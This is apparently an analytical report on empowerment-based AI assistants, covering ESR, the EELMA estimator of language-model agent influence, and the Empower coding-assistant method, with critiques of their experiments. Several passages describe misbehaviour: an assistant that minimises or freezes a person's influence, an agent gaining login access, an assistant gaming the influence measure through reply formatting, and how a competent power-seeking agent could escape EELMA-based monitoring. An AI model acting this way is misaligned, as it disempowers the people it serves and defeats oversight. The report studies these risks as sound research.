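Someone has to decide before training starts whose influence counts. Myers and colleagues raised this when they introduced ESR, a method that assumes one person. They note that this person could stand for everyone other than the assistant, but that it would be easy to single out one individual instead. Because power has historically been unequal, they urge care in choosing whose influence to maximise.

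Treating everyone as one combined person avoids singling out anyone to favour, but it doesn't protect each person's influence. If two people independently control 2 bits each, their combined influence is 4 bits. It is also 4 bits if one person controls all 4 and the other controls none.

Myers and colleagues also warn that changing the sign of the objective produces an assistant that minimises a person's influence, which someone could use to handicap political opponents. The change would be trivial, because ESR's reward is the difference between two scores and swapping them reverses its sign. Mutual information can't fall below 0, so such an assistant would try to stop the person's actions from affecting what happens. Even without the sign change, the assistant that learned to freeze the bystander came close to this for four steps at a time.

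## Estimating influence when states and actions are text

A language-model agent reads a web page or a customer's message, writes a command or a reply, and then reads what comes back. Song and colleagues built EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents) to estimate effective empowerment from records of these interactions. EELMA measures how far the agent's actions shape what happens next, whereas ESR measures a person's influence. Song and colleagues use it to evaluate agents, not to train them. They released the method in September 2025, and a revised version appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

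### Why counting fails on text

Counting futures works in a small gridworld but fails with text, because the same state can be worded in many ways. "The agent sits at (2, 3)" and "the agent rests comfortably at (2, 3)" describe the same position, but a program that compares strings counts them as two states.

If no description ever occurs twice, each recorded state has exactly one action and one future. That future has probability 1 whether or not the action is known, so the measured influence is 0 bits regardless of what the agent can do. When Song and colleagues had a small language model reword every gridworld state, the average influence found by counting fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits.

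Texts also differ in length, from a board position that fits on one line to a web page that can have thousands of words, but the scoring networks need inputs of a fixed size.

### From a transcript to one number

EELMA deals with both problems by turning each text into a short list of numbers before it compares anything. The steps are:

1. **Sampling.** The program takes a state, the agent's action and a later state from the same record. As in ESR, the gap between the two states is random.
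2. **Embedding.** A text-embedding model, trained beforehand on other text, converts each of the three into a list of numbers. The list has the same length for any text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small trainable layer then compresses it to 32 numbers.
3. **Scoring.** The program adds the action's list to the state's list. One network processes the state with and without the action, and another processes the future. Their inner products give an action score and a baseline score, which EELMA trains with InfoNCE on batches of 256. The mismatched futures come from other records.
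4. **Averaging.** The program subtracts the baseline score from the action score at each recorded moment. The average of these differences is the agent's effective empowerment.

Training takes about 10,000 steps, or four hours on one graphics card.

The matching differs from ESR's in one respect that affects the result. In EELMA's procedure, as first published, the networks learn only to pick the future for each present, and not the reverse as well. Each score can then keep a leftover that varies from one present to the next, and nothing forces the leftovers in the two scores to cancel. An agent's number could therefore be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to its influence. (This inference is this report's own.)

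The 2026 version also uses reworded gridworld states to test how much of the embedding model to retrain. Without retraining, the typical error was 0.107 bits, which is large compared with an average influence of 0.134. LoRA, a technique that adds a small number of trainable values to a frozen model, cut the error to 0.056. Retraining the last two layers or the whole model made training collapse. Unexpectedly, the smallest of the three models tested had the lowest error, 0.034 bits.

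### Checking the estimate in two games

Song and colleagues validated EELMA in games small enough to estimate influence by counting. In a text version of a gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five board with boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved four disks between three rods. The rule against placing a larger disk on a smaller one leaves 81 possible arrangements. The researchers collected 800 records in all.

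The estimates followed the expected pattern. Influence was very low when fixed boxes left the agent only two squares, higher when it had an open route, and higher still when it could move the boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, influence was higher with the disks spread out than with all on one rod. Legal moves also scored significantly higher than illegal moves, which change nothing.

The averages in bits, with and without rewording, were:

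| Game | Counting | EELMA | Counting, reworded | EELMA, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.134 | 0.149 | 0.011 | 0.155 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 0.295 | 0.223 | 0.082 | 0.025 |

In the gridworld, rewording barely affects EELMA's estimate. In Tower of Hanoi, it reduces the estimate to less than a tenth of the true value, and even counting is more accurate. The 2025 version of the paper claimed that EELMA handles varied wording effectively. The 2026 version reports the same averages but says EELMA handles varied wording only partially.

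Some of the damage may come from the rewording itself. One published example describes a stack of four disks as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first", which would puzzle a human reader as well. The 2025 version also gives a typical error of only 0.127 bits per state for reworded Tower of Hanoi. That is hard to square with averages that differ by 0.27 bits, because a typical error can't be smaller than the gap between the averages unless the two calculations weight the states differently or come from different runs. (This check is this report's own.)

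Song and colleagues also asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge the agent's influence directly, and found its scores 10 to 25 times too high. But their prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10, with anything up to 2 meaning minimal influence, while the true values are fractions of a bit. The comparison therefore mostly shows that the scales differ.

### Influence and performance in the games

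Song and colleagues next varied the agent, collecting 1,600 records in a four-by-four gridworld with six movable boxes and 800 in Tower of Hanoi. When the agent was not told to reason step by step before acting, its influence fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in Tower of Hanoi. Letting it remember its last three responses raised its influence in Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Influence increased with model size in the Qwen2.5 family but showed no clear trend with size in the Gemma and Llama families. Across these variations, agents with more influence generally earned more reward.

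One would expect this in a game where a bad agent repeats illegal moves, which leave the board unchanged and so lower both influence and reward. On a website, an agent can fail in ways that still change what it sees, such as opening the wrong pages.

### Web tasks

WebArena is a benchmark of working copies of websites. Song and colleagues ran three models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3) on a code-hosting site (GitLab), a forum (Reddit), a shop, and the shop's administration pages. Each model attempted 105 to 187 tasks per site, such as finding the price range of a printer, and completed 5% to 17% of them. Song and colleagues also added goals written by language models to train the estimator on more varied behaviour. These goals didn't count towards the reward.

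They report correlations between influence and reward of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the sites. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means there is no linear relation, and −1 means the points lie on a falling straight line. The reward here is discounted, so a task completed quickly gets a higher reward than one completed slowly. The table below repeats the calculation from their published results and adds the plain success rate (this report's own calculation).

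| Site | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shop | −0.11 | −0.99 |

Each correlation is calculated from three models. With so few points, chance alone produces a correlation of at least 0.94 in absolute value more than one time in five, under the usual assumptions. Across all 12 combinations of model and site, which aren't independent, the rank correlation is 0.43 with discounted reward and 0.10 with success rate.

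The Reddit results help explain the difference. GPT-4o completed 15 of 106 tasks and o3 completed 18 of 105, but GPT-4o had far more measured influence, 0.71 bits against 0.39. It also averaged fewer steps on the tasks it completed, about 14 against 20. GPT-4o-mini completed only five tasks but measured 0.42 bits, slightly above o3. The estimate may partly reflect how much each step changes the environment, which would penalise a model that spends steps on checking or reading. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

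Song and colleagues offer a different explanation for why influence didn't track reward at all in the shop. The tasks there require reasoning about prices, so an agent may reach the right page and still give a wrong answer. If so, influence reflects how well an agent navigates but not how well it reasons about prices.

The 2026 version adds a tool-use benchmark, τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests. Song and colleagues report that influence also predicts performance there, and they now present the measure as a complement to success rates. The 2025 abstract contained the stronger claim that goal-based evaluations fail to capture general capability.

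### Logging in

EELMA can also score single actions, which might help people notice when an agent gains access to something important. To test this, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Without the memory, it failed to log in on all 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini failed on all 182.

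Typing correct login details scored 0.365 bits on average and typing wrong ones scored −0.127, a significant difference (p < 0.001). Most of the difference came from passwords. The difference for usernames wasn't significant, perhaps because the agent typed only 22 wrong ones and a correct username does nothing until a correct password follows.

The negative average is a warning about the estimator. For any given state and action, the true value, averaged over the futures that can follow, is never below 0. With 287 wrong attempts, the figure of −0.127 could be partly sampling noise, but it could also come from the leftovers that EELMA's matching doesn't remove. (This argument is this report's own.)

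The test also provides little evidence about agents that seek access nobody intended them to have, because the agent's instructions gave the address of the password page and the task required logging in. Song and colleagues also do not report how many harmless actions would set off an alarm sensitive enough to catch the logins.

A competent agent would be harder to catch than a clumsy one. The score compares what follows an action with what usually follows in that state, so an action that the agent nearly always takes can't score highly. If it types the correct password on nine out of ten visits to the login page, the average score for doing so is at most log₂ (1 ÷ 0.9), or 0.15 bits. If it does so every time, the score is 0, although the login opens just as many pages. (The example is this report's own.)

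Song and colleagues name two further limits. More options don't always give a person more power, since one good job offer can strengthen a negotiator more than several poor ones. The measure also leaves out indirect power, such as changing what other people believe.

### The agent's influence and the person's

An assistant can have a lot of influence while the person it serves has none. Suppose a customer wants one of four flights, each equally likely, and tells the assistant which. If the assistant ignores her and books one at random, its own action carries 2 bits about the booking and her request carries 0. If it books the flight she asked for, her request carries 2 bits. The assistant's action now carries 0, because anyone who has read the request already knows what it will do. EELMA would give the disobedient assistant the higher score. (The example is this report's own.)

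The correlation with performance doesn't remove this problem, because it comes from agents that were all trying to complete tasks, and an agent trained to raise the measure would have a different goal. An agent that clicks at random among eight links to different pages has 3 bits of influence over the next page but completes almost nothing. In the games, step-by-step reasoning raised both influence and reward, but raising influence by other means might not raise reward.

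Song and colleagues see the measure as a possible training objective. Their project plan, *EELMA* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), lists both integration with reinforcement learning and monitoring for power-seeking, and the 2026 version suggests using the estimator to improve language-model agents. Training an agent to increase its own influence would conflict with monitoring, because it would reward the behaviour that monitoring is supposed to flag. Yang and colleagues and Ellis and colleagues instead aim to increase a person's influence, though neither group uses this estimator.

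### Turning the estimator towards a person

The first change would be to log the person's actions instead of the agent's. In customer service, these are her messages; in a shared document, they are her edits and decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The assistant's behavior would be treated as part of the process by which her actions lead to results. As with ESR, the logs would also need to include people with different goals in similar situations.

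Someone would then have to decide what counts as her future state. The conversation is the easiest thing to record, but her messages stay in it. A customer who asks to cancel a booking half the time and to change it the other half would have 1 bit of influence over the later transcript, even if the assistant refused both requests. If the future state were the booking record alone, her influence would correctly be 0 bits. The same problem may affect EELMA's web results. The text that each agent read included its own previous action, and Song and colleagues don't say whether they removed it before embedding the page. If they didn't, an action could help to predict the next state simply because it was quoted there.

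The estimator would also need updates as the assistant changes, or it would soon be scoring texts unlike any it was trained on. ESR updates its networks throughout training, but EELMA trains once on a fixed set of records.

Even an up-to-date estimator rewards differences between embeddings, and an assistant that writes part of the future text can easily create such differences. It could answer every cancellation request with a numbered list and every change request with a paragraph, and do nothing else. The person's request would then predict the later text perfectly. Excluding the assistant's replies from the future state would prevent this, except in tasks where the text is the product, such as writing a report or a program.

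The embedding can also miss differences that matter. Two payment orders that differ by one digit in the account number may get almost the same embedding, though the money goes to different people. An assistant that sent the payment to the wrong account would then lose very little reward. Recording the outcome directly would avoid this problem where the outcome exists in a structured form, such as a bank balance or a booking, and counting might then be enough to measure the person's influence over it.

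## How Empower trains a coding assistant to stop where code becomes hard to predict

EELMA has to learn from records how text responds to an action, and its estimates can go wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Instead of learning such an estimate, Empower uses the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to code. It trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where the code becomes hard to predict. Ellis and colleagues released the method in October 2025, and it appeared at ICML in 2026.

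### Suggesting text and letting the programmer continue

Empower addresses a common annoyance with coding assistants. A programmer accepts a large block of suggested code that starts well, then spends time fixing the one part that rests on a wrong assumption. Training the assistant to imitate experts doesn't prevent this, because realistic code can still solve the wrong problem. The assistant could ask the programmer what she wants, but every question interrupts her work.

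In the formal model, the state is the program text so far. Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or symbols. At each turn, the assistant suggests tokens to add at the end. The programmer accepts or rejects them and then writes a token of her own, or declares the program finished. Suppose the program has 50 tokens and the assistant suggests eight. After she writes her own token, the program has 59 if she accepted the suggestion and 51 if she rejected it. In this model she cannot delete or change earlier text, which matters later for the argument about influence.

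Empower trains the assistant on finished programs. It picks a random point in a program, treats everything before that point as the state, and takes the suggestion from the text that follows. Nobody has to rate suggestions, because Ellis and colleagues assume that a programmer would accept text she went on to write. The remaining choice is how much of that text the assistant should learn to write.

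According to the ICML abstract by Ellis and colleagues, the method needs only examples of human-written text. In the 2025 experiments, a language model, Google's Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the examples instead. It attempted 4,138 problems from the contest site Codeforces once each, and the researchers kept its programs whether or not they worked.

### The longest predictable continuation

To choose the length of a suggestion, Empower uses the rule

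$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \log \frac{1}{\hat\pi(\ell_{n+j} \mid \ell_{1:n+j-1})}, \qquad i^* = \text{the largest } i \text{ with } S_i < \eta.$$

Here n is the number of tokens in the program so far, and $\ell_{n+j}$ is the j-th token after that point in the finished program. A language model, the *scoring model* $\hat\pi$, gives each token a probability based on all the text before it. A token's surprise is the logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. The paper uses base 2, so a token with a probability of ½ has a surprise of 1 bit. $S_i$ is the total surprise of the next i tokens. The rule takes the longest continuation whose total surprise stays below the threshold η, which means that its joint probability, the product of the individual probabilities, stays above $2^{-\eta}$.

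Suppose a programmer has typed "for i" and the finished program continues "in range(n". The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Probability | Joint probability so far | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
| range | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.10 bits |
| ( | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.26 bits |
| n | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.99 bits |

With η = 0.32, the joint probability must stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to continue "for i" with "in range(" and stop, leaving the programmer to decide how many times the loop runs. With η = 4, the joint probability only has to stay above 0.06, so the suggestion includes "n" and continues into the next part of the program.

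Ellis and colleagues do all these calculations before training. They then fine-tune the assistant by training an existing model further on the selected continuations. The assistant learns from these examples where suggestions tend to end, so no program checks the threshold while the programmer types.

### How much the threshold lets through

Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 with a simulated programmer and η = 4 with real people, after a pilot study in which participants tended to prefer the higher value. A fair coin toss carries 1 bit of surprise, so with a threshold of 0.32 bits, a suggestion can't include even one choice between two options that the scoring model considers equally likely. With a threshold of 4 bits, it can include three such choices, or one choice among 15 equally likely options.

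The higher setting also fits poorly with the ICML lay summary, in which Ellis and colleagues describe training on text that the assistant "is confident every human would write". At that setting, a continuation to which the scoring model assigns only a 7% probability would still qualify for training.

The probabilities that the thresholds correspond to also depend on the base of the logarithm. Machine-learning software usually uses natural logarithms. If the experiments used them without conversion, the two thresholds would correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.02 instead of 0.80 and 0.06. The example above would still give the same result at the lower threshold.

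Because surprise adds up, a suggestion can end at a point where nothing is left to decide. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a suggestion at η = 0.32 ends after 22 tokens, and one at η = 4 ends after 275. Ellis and colleagues describe the end of a suggestion as a decision point, but it can also be the place where many small doubts have used up the allowance. Where the suggestion starts matters as well. If it began at "range" instead of "in", slightly more of the allowance would be left when it reached "n". (The figures in this part are this report's own arithmetic.)

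It still makes sense to add up the uncertainty across tokens. A rule that stopped only at a token below 80% would let through 20 tokens in a row at 95% each, even though the chance that all 20 are right is only 36%.

### Keeping the problem out of view

The scoring model is an untrained copy of the assistant. It sees the code so far but not the problem the programmer is solving, so its probabilities average over the tasks that could have led to this code. For example, "import sys" could begin thousands of programs, so the lines after it are hard to predict, while the code that follows a function name like "shortest_path" is much easier to predict.

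Earlier examples showed that a person generates little information once her goal is known. Empower avoids this by hiding the problem statement from the scoring model. If the model were given the statement, it could predict more of the solution, and the rule would train the assistant to write those parts as well.

The assistant doesn't receive the problem statement either, but its prompt includes an instruction to "try to infer what the human wants" to write next from the code she has already written. Predicting the next token always involves some inference of this kind, because a likely token is one that suits many of the tasks she could be working on. So although Empower doesn't estimate a reward, it still relies on a model of what programmers tend to want. This is one reason Empower, unlike ESR, can work without trial and error alongside a person.

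### From predictability to influence

The link to effective empowerment begins with a single token. Let $\ell^H_{n+1}$ be the token that the programmer writes next and $\ell^+$ the future text. Then

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The second term after the equals sign is the uncertainty about her token that remains for someone who has seen the future text. Because this term can't be negative, her influence is at most the entropy of her next token, as mentioned earlier.

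To calculate the entropy, one would need the probability of every token she might write. As Ellis and colleagues explain on their project page, they assume that a pre-trained language model is a reasonable substitute for the programmer. They then estimate the entropy from the one token in the finished program:

$$\hat H = -\log \hat\pi(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

This estimates entropy, which is average surprise, from the surprise of a single draw. Empower therefore does not need the contrastive estimator that ESR trains.

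The paper's derivation covers one token, but the rule scores whole continuations. The derivation extends easily if we treat a run of tokens as a single action. The influence of that action is at most the entropy of the run, and the run's total surprise is a one-sample estimate of that entropy.

A single sample can mislead, though. Suppose that 60% of programmers choose one option and 40% another, but the scoring model assigns them 90% and 10%. The entropy of the choice is 0.97 bits, while the estimated surprise, averaged over many programs, is 1.42 bits. Errors in the scoring model can only raise this average, so a rule based on it would err toward stopping early. But the actual rule uses only one sample. In the 60% of programs with the common option, the surprise is 0.15 bits, so even at η = 0.32 the suggestion can continue past a choice on which programmers are almost evenly split. In the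 other 40%, the surprise is 3.32 bits and the suggestion stops.

The assistant therefore sees many examples in which it writes the common option and none in which it writes the rare one. A well-calibrated scoring model would limit this to choices that really are lopsided, but it would still favour the usual option. (This example is this report's own.)

### When text can only grow

An upper bound shows that a programmer loses little influence by letting the assistant write predictable text, but not that she gains much by writing the unpredictable text herself. A token can have high entropy and still have little effect on what follows.

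In the formal model, the missing half follows from the rule that text can only grow. Any token she writes stays in the program, so someone who sees the future text knows exactly which token it was. The remaining uncertainty, $H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n})$, is 0, and the bound becomes an equality:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The programmer's influence is then simply how unpredictable she is. If she typed tokens at random, she would have the greatest influence possible, although the program would never run. (This observation is this report's own. Ellis and colleagues give only the inequality.)

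Text that is hard to predict may have little influence on the distant future, because programmers can delete it. Suppose a programmer adds a line that prints a value while she looks for a bug, then removes it. The line's wording may have been hard to predict, but an observer could learn little from it about the finished file. A measure of influence on the distant future would give that line little weight. Empower's derivation sets γ to 0, so only the next state counts, and the rule would treat the line like any other unpredictable text.

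Letting the assistant write the predictable text can increase the programmer's influence under the full objective, which adds up influence over time. Suppose a very long program repeats a pattern of nine tokens that anyone could predict, followed by one choice between two equally likely options. If the programmer writes everything herself and γ = 0.9, her total influence is 0.59 bits, because each choice comes only after nine steps with no choice. If the assistant writes the nine tokens each time, she makes a choice at every step and the total is 10 bits. This captures Ellis and colleagues' idea that people should quickly reach the points where they have many choices.

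The same objective would also reward an assistant for taking her to unpredictable points that she has no reason to visit. It could open a quotation mark in the middle of a calculation, for instance, because almost anything can follow one. Empower avoids this because it trains the assistant to imitate existing programs. It never optimises the measure of influence directly, so the imitation is what keeps the assistant on a sensible path. (Both examples are this report's own.)

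### An arbitrary name and a decisive digit

Ellis and colleagues want the assistant to leave important design decisions to the programmer. Two small examples with invented probabilities show that a decision's unpredictability can be a poor measure of its importance.

Suppose first she is about to name a variable that holds a sum, and eight names, such as "total", "result" and "ans", are equally likely. Her choice carries 3 bits, so at η = 0.32 the suggestion stops and she has to type the name. But the program behaves the same whichever name she picks. Equivalent ways of writing a calculation cause the same problem. If half of programmers write "x += 1" and half write "x = x + 1", the choice carries 1 bit, though both add one to x.

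In the second case, she is writing a program that finds a way through a maze and keeps a list, called "queue", of squares to explore next. The instruction "queue.pop(0)" takes the oldest square from the list, so the search spreads out evenly and finds a shortest route. If she writes "queue.pop()" instead, the program takes the newest square and follows one path as far as it goes before trying another, so its route can be much longer.

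Suppose the scoring model gives the 0 a probability of 95%, because people usually write it after the word "queue". The surprise of the 0 is then 0.07 bits, so the assistant learns to fill it in. The choice carries 0.29 bits of information on average, about a tenth as much as the variable name, but it determines the algorithm.

One could measure influence on what the program does instead of on its text. The variable name would then correctly carry 0 bits. But the digit would still carry at most 0.29 bits, because an action can't carry more information about any future than its own entropy. Ordinary empowerment, which takes the maximum over all ways of choosing, would give the digit 1 bit if the two versions always produced different routes. Effective empowerment gives a predictable choice little weight even when much depends on it, as with the rarely used fire exit.

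The programmer can still reject the suggestion, or accept it and then correct it in a real editor, but she has to notice the problem first. In *R-U-SURE?*, Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to overlook mistakes in the output of automated systems. A wrong but plausible digit at the end of an otherwise correct line is easy to miss.

The risk would be greater in the applications that Ellis and colleagues propose beyond coding. They suggest that an assistant could predict when a person would take an action and take it for her. Nearly everyone who fills in a payment form then presses "confirm", so that click is highly predictable, but few people would want an assistant to press it without asking.

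### Earlier tools that stop or leave gaps

Several years before Empower, researchers had built coding assistants that respond to their own uncertainty, without using the idea of empowerment. *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Grammformer, which leaves a gap where it is unsure and then continues. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has stored the first command-line argument in a variable and is about to store the second. The code doesn't determine what the new variable should be called, so Grammformer suggests a gap followed by "= sys.argv[2]", and the developer only has to fill in the name, which was "ID".

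Empower's assistant can't do this, because its suggestions run from left to right without gaps. If it stops before the name, it offers nothing until she has typed the name. She loses little in this case, since the assistant can then complete the rest of the line.

Guo and colleagues had no training data with gaps, so they used reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was RegexAcc, which gives a suggestion 0 if anything outside its gaps is wrong. Otherwise, the score is the share of the correct tokens it contains. The "sys.argv" suggestion contains seven of the eight correct tokens by this report's count, so it scores 0.875. The other half of the reward measured overlap with the correct text and gave partial credit for near misses.

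They tested several versions on about 318,000 unfinished statements in the programming language C#:

| Version | RegexAcc | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Always completes the statement | 0.42 | 7.1 tokens |
| Learns where to stop, with no gaps before the end | 0.45 | 5.3 tokens |
| Leaves gaps, stops at a fixed probability threshold | 0.45 | 5.8 tokens |
| Grammformer, learns where to leave gaps | 0.47 | 7.5 tokens |

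Stopping early made suggestions more accurate but shorter. Grammformer improved accuracy without shortening them. It also did somewhat better than the version with a fixed threshold, which suggests that a single probability cut-off is usable but not the best rule. Grammformer is slower, however, because it has to process the partial suggestion again after every expansion. The researchers measured agreement with existing code, and called for user studies on how people would trade completeness against accuracy.

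R-U-SURE starts from the same kind of language model as Empower but justifies its suggestions differently. Johnson and colleagues draw 31 completions from the model and treat each as a program the user might want. They take the most likely completion as a draft and search for the version that would be most useful on average across all 31. Depending on the task, R-U-SURE can highlight uncertain parts of the draft or cut it short.

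Usefulness depends on how much editing the user would have to do. In a simplified version, a correct token earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If R-U-SURE highlights a token as uncertain, it earns 0.7 when correct and loses 0.3 when wrong, since the user will check it. If each token is considered separately, it is worth showing plainly when it has more than a 70% chance of being right, highlighting between 30% and 70%, and leaving out below 30% (this report's calculation). These cut-offs follow from the points assigned to helping and to getting in the way. Empower's η can't be interpreted this way, and Ellis and colleagues used a pilot to choose its value for the study with people.

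Johnson and colleagues compared R-U-SURE with simpler rules for choosing a suggestion's length, including a fixed number of lines and a cut-off on single tokens. Another of these rules, almost the same as Empower's, shows a suggestion until the joint probability falls below a threshold. R-U-SURE balanced correct and incorrect characters better than all the simpler rules.

The joint probability did even worse at finding which parts of a suggestion a programmer would need to change. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed edits and false alarms, R-U-SURE scored 72, the best single-token rule 64, and the best joint-probability rule 42. This is probably because a joint probability can't rise again after an uncertain token, so the rule marks everything that follows, including text that would be right regardless. By Johnson and colleagues' own measure of usefulness, however, R-U-SURE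 scored only slightly higher than the joint-probability rule, 84.4 against 83.5.

Empower has a practical advantage over R-U-SURE because it does its scoring in advance. R-U-SURE took between a second and a minute for each suggestion, too long for text that should appear as someone types. Johnson and colleagues had also explored training a fast model to reproduce R-U-SURE's output. Broadly like Empower, that approach works out good stopping points first and then teaches them to a model.

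### What the empowerment argument adds

Someone could have arrived at Empower's rule without thinking about influence, just by wanting a coding assistant to make fewer mistakes, because high-probability text is usually correct and correct suggestions save time. R-U-SURE reaches similar behaviour by treating the person's goal as unknown and estimating how useful each suggestion would be, which is close to the approach Empower is meant to replace. So the fact that an assistant stops at uncertain points is not by itself evidence for either theory.

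Ellis and colleagues argue for Empower partly on the grounds that it is general. Language models first learn by predicting text, with no human ratings. Later training to make them helpful usually depends on feedback from people or on tasks with answers that a program can check. Empower extends the first kind of training to making models helpful. Ellis and colleagues expect the same principle to apply to writing and to using applications, with a suitable scoring model for each. They also see their contribution as recognising that a language model's uncertainty can identify important decisions. In the ICML summary, they say that the mathematical framework "can become remarkably simple when used in the real world".

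The framework also gives a reason to stop that doesn't depend on accuracy. Suppose an assistant could guess a programmer's design correctly 85% of the time. If she values making the decision herself, there is a case for leaving it to her even though the guess would usually save her time. But Empower can't take her preference into account. At η = 0.32, it would train the assistant to write a design that has an 85% probability, just as a rule based only on accuracy would.

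The two justifications would lead to different assistants if researchers measured influence in more detail. A measure based on what a program does would let the assistant choose a variable name freely, whereas a confidence rule would make it stop at a name it couldn't confidently predict. In an editor that allows deletion, a measure that covered a longer period would give more weight to code that lasts. Both measures would require estimating how the programmer's choices affect later states, which Empower avoids by simplifying the problem.

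They could also differ on who gets the task description. A developer who wants accurate suggestions would normally give it to both the assistant and the scoring model, so that both work from the same information. The empowerment argument gives a reason to withhold it from the scoring model, because the programmer's choices look more predictable once her goal is known. Ellis and colleagues don't report a version in which the scoring model is given the description, so the effect of this choice is unknown.

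The experiments also don't include another assistant that stops when its confidence drops. The alternatives tested either have a length limit, learn from continuations of fixed or random length, or have no restriction. The most informative addition would be the untrained assistant with its suggestions cut off at the same joint probability while the programmer types. If it did as well as Empower, the benefit would come from the stopping rule alone, and fine-tuning would mainly save computation.

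## Testing Empower with a simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower with a language model simulating the programmer. This let them run each version of the assistant on hundreds of problems, and they used test cases to check automatically whether each finished program worked. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated benchmark of competitive programming problems. They used only its sixth release, to reduce the chance that the problems were in the models' training data.

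### A session between two language models

The simulated programmer was either Google's Gemma-3-27B-it or Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 27 and 70 billion parameters (the values that a model learns in training). The three assistants were smaller: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, with 8 to 14 billion. The programmer had the problem statement and the assistant had only the code so far. Each round went as follows:

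1. The assistant retypes the current program exactly and adds its suggestion at the end. A copying mistake raises an error.
2. The programmer compares the program with and without the suggestion, writes down its thoughts, and then answers with one word: accept, reject or finish.
3. Unless it has finished, the programmer adds up to 10 tokens of its own.

A session lasts at most 50 rounds, so the programmer can write no more than 500 tokens. The program can be longer only if the programmer accepts some of the assistant's suggestions.

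Ellis and colleagues' published prompts tell the simulated programmer to accept any suggestion that introduces no bugs and either helps solve the problem or improves the code, and not to reject a suggestion for being minor or short. These instructions probably raise the acceptance rate of assistants that suggest little at a time, even though a person might find a stream of tiny suggestions distracting.

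The programmer can't delete anything either, and the prompts forbid a second attempt at the solution. One bad suggestion can therefore ruin a program unless later code happens to work around it. Suppose a programmer accepts 20 suggestions and each has a 2% chance of containing a fatal bug that it overlooks. The program then survives 67% of the time. At 5% per suggestion, it survives only 36% of the time. A person would run the tests, find the bug and remove it. The simulated setting therefore gives a cautious assistant a larger advantage than a real editor would. (The example is this report's own.)

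### What the assistants trained on

Ellis and colleagues used the Codeforces programs that Gemma wrote to train only the assistants that would help Gemma. They had Llama write a new set to train the assistants that would help Llama. They kept a fifth of the examples for testing and trained on the rest in a single pass.

Each assistant therefore trained on programs written by the same model it later helped. Learning that model's habits could explain some of Empower's lead over untrained assistants, but not any lead over the other fine-tuned assistants, which trained on the same programs. No test paired an assistant trained on Gemma's programs with Llama, or the reverse. Such a test would be useful, since Laidlaw and colleagues found in their building game that some assistants did much worse with simulated people they hadn't trained with.

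Empower used its lower threshold, 0.32 bits. The alternatives were:

- **Untrained, no cap.** The original model suggests as much as it likes.
- **Untrained, 10-token cap.** The same model, with each suggestion cut off after 10 tokens. This checks whether short suggestions are enough.
- **Fine-tuned on a fixed length.** The assistant learns to write the next 10 or 20 tokens of a program and then stop.
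- **Fine-tuned on random lengths.** The same, but with continuations of 1 to 30 tokens.

The fine-tuned versions are the closest comparison for the stopping rule, because they differ from Empower mainly in where each training example ends. Ellis and colleagues also list an untrained assistant with a 20-token cap, the assistant they compared with Empower in the study with people. Unfortunately, neither table of simulated results includes it.

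### Counting effort as well as success

Ellis and colleagues report pass@1, which is the share of problems whose single submitted program passes every test, and the acceptance rate. Each can mislead. A programmer may accept a suggestion that looks right and contains a bug, or reject nearly everything and solve the problem without help. They therefore introduced the *discounted pass rate*, which also counts how much the programmer had to read and write. For one problem it is

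$$\mathrm{DPR} = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \times 0.999^{\,0.1 \times \text{tokens read} \,+\, 0.5 \times \text{tokens written}}.$$

The first factor is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, so an incorrect program scores 0 however little work the programmer did. If a programmer reads 300 suggested tokens, writes 200 and ends up with a correct program, the exponent is 30 + 100 = 130 and the score is 0.999¹³⁰, or 0.88. If the assistant writes 100 of those 200 tokens instead, the programmer reads 400 and writes 100, and the score rises to 0.91.

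Ellis and colleagues chose the weights to reflect that checking code is often easier than writing it, and to keep long but correct solutions from scoring close to 0. The weights imply a break-even point. Reading a token costs 0.1 and not having to write it saves 0.5, so a suggestion reduces the expected effort only if the programmer accepts it more than one time in five. (This calculation is this report's own and assumes that accepting doesn't affect whether the program is correct.)

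### Which assistants led to working programs

With Gemma as the programmer, pass@1 was:

| Version of the assistant | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.8% | 17.6% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | 8.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuned on 10 tokens | 10.1% | 6.2% | 10.1% |
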